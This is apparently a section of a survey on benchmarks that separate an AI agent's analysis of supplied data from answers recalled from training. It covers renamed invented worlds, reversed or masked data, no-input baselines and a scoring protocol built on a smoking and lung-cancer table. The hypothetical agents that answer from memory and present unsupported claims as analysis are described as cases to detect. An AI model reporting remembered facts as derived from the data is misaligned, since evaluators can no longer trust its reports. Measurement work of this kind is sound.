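Facts about an invented world don't age in the same way, because nothing outside the benchmark mentions them. Gu and colleagues built two sets of documents that describe the same network of 161,000 facts. One set uses real names and the other replaces them with invented ones. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, and Toronto becomes Metrovale. Related names change together, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The sentences are otherwise identical, and each question about the real world has an equivalent about the invented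 one.

Using both worlds helps to explain failures. If an agent fails in the invented world alone, the reasoning may be too hard for it, or it may be missing background knowledge that it normally relies on. Gu and colleagues therefore measure what they call the knowledge advantage:

knowledge advantage = score in the real world − score in the invented world

They calculate it with and without documents. The documents raised scores in both worlds and sometimes narrowed the gap, but did not close it. This agrees with *MemoReason*, which found that models reason better about familiar material.

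Renaming doesn't remove general knowledge, such as the fact that hospitals have doctors, and Gu and colleagues deliberately leave it in place. This is a serious limitation for the patient table. Even if a designer invented the hospital, the town and every patient, general knowledge would still lead the model to predict more lung cancer among the smokers.

*MemDerive* goes further by inventing the records. Its 10 scenarios contain 4,692 events and 1,503 questions, and the designers can generate new scenarios whenever models may have trained on the old ones. When given all the necessary records, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 96.0% of the questions correctly, so the questions are clear.

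But invented tasks may not predict performance on real ones. *MemDerive* covers only travel expenses, shopping and university degree planning, and its records are generated from templates and rules. On LongMemEval, an older benchmark of long conversations, the memory system Mem0 scored 84.0% and a simple keyword search scored 78.6%. On *MemDerive*, Mem0 scored 48.3% and the keyword search 58.3%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the older benchmark misses an important ability. The ranking may also have reversed because the invented records are unlike those people keep.

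### Altered data and masked names

A designer who wants to keep real data can reverse the result, as in the swapped smoker column or the altered dossiers in *DISCERN*.

One drawback of altering the inputs is that the model may detect the change, as Qwen2.5-14B did with altered dates. A swapped smoker column is easier to detect if the table also records cigarettes per day. Another drawback is that the answer key marks a true statement about the world as wrong, which is fair only if the question clearly asks about the table.

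Pairing the altered data with the original makes guessing less useful. Yu and Tian describe a benchmark by Shelton and colleagues (2025) that puts each question to an agent in two environments that require different answers, so an agent that gives the same answer in both gets at least one wrong. An agent that guesses "yes" or "no" at random would still get both right a quarter of the time, so it helps to ask for a number as well.

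Masking the variable names, for example as "exposure X" and "disease Y", leaves the data intact and doesn't make any true statement false. But a model could still guess the names from another column, such as one that records packs per day. A designer can test for this by asking the model what X and Y are, then replace any table whose subject it identifies. Masking can also remove information that a competent analyst would need.

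### Running the task without inputs

A no-input baseline is the cheapest method because it needs no new questions, but it only puts limits on memory's contribution.

The gain from adding the inputs can also be misleading, as *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) explains. Suppose two agents each improve from 20% to 50% when they receive a large set of documents, but with only the relevant passages the first would score 60% and the second 90%. The first has achieved 30 of a possible 40 points of improvement and the second 30 of 70, so the first makes better use of the full set. Running the task a third time with only the relevant passages reveals this difference.

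### A protocol for the smoking example

No single method is enough for the patient table. Fresh records don't prevent an informed guess, and a joint score can't detect post-rationalisation. A benchmark could combine several methods as follows.

1. **Define the inputs and permitted background.** Use a table of 400 patients, with columns for age, smoking (yes or no) and lung cancer. Of the 200 smokers, 30 have lung cancer. Of the 200 non-smokers, 10 do. Permit English, arithmetic and ordinary statistics, but not medical findings about smoking. State that a blank cell means "unknown".
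2. **Ask for a report as well as an answer.** The agent has to say whether lung cancer is more common among the smokers in this table, give both rates and report anything else the table shows about smoking. The open part matters because a short answer gives the agent no opportunity to add a remembered fact. Allow outside knowledge only if the agent labels it as such.
3. **Run the task with the data.** Save the code, its output and the agent's notes along with the report.
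4. **Run it without the data.** Do this once with permission to decline and once with an instruction to guess, because some models reveal what they know only when they have to answer.
5. **Run it with the effect reversed.** Swap "yes" and "no" in the smoking column, so that 10 of the 200 smokers and 30 of the 200 non-smokers have lung cancer. Look for other places that reveal the original result, such as file names and column descriptions.
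6. **Repeat with other subjects.** One table can't rank agents, so use perhaps 100, each with a well-known effect.

The wording of the prompt should stay the same in every run, apart from the instruction to guess. Commey found that adding a few general rules to a prompt cut the number of citation tests Qwen 2.5 passed from 26 to 9 out of 30.

The marking then produces three main results. The answer score records whether the agent identified the right group and gave the right rates. The joint score also requires that the agent's code and output establish that answer. The third result counts true but unsupported claims anywhere in the report, and false claims must be counted separately.

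Suppose an agent writes: "Lung cancer was three times as common among the smokers (15% against 5%). The risk rises with the number of years a person has smoked." If its code produced only the two rates, the report earns full marks on the answer score and the joint score, and the second sentence adds one to the count of true but unsupported claims. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the agent would get no credit for its sound analysis because of that sentence.

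In the reversed run, the agent should report more lung cancer among the non-smokers. If it adds that this contradicts medical research and that someone should check the smoking column, it should keep full marks. If it reports more lung cancer among the smokers without mentioning the discrepancy, it gets no marks for the answer, and its claim about smokers in general counts as true but unsupported.

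Agents X and Y from the earlier arithmetic show why the results need to stay separate. Out of 100 tables, X can derive 60 answers and remember 10, while Y can derive 40 and remember 45. For simplicity, the example scores only whether each agent identifies the right group. Suppose both agents analyse the original data whenever they can and otherwise rely on memory, but with the reversed data they use a remembered answer whenever they have one.

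| Result, out of 100 tables | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, original data | 64 | 67 |
| Correct answers, no data | 10 | 45 |
| Correct and grounded answers, original data | 60 | 40 |
| True but unsupported answers, original data | 4 | 27 |
| Correct answers, reversed data | 54 | 22 |

Y has the higher answer score, but X leads by 20 points on the joint score. The reversed data also show how often each agent could analyse a table correctly but answered from memory instead, which the joint score can't show. This happened on 18 of the reversed tables for Y and six for X. Results from real agents may be less clear-cut.

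Judge models wrongly reject many supported claims, so someone has to check the flagged claims against the table, the code and its output before publishing the count.
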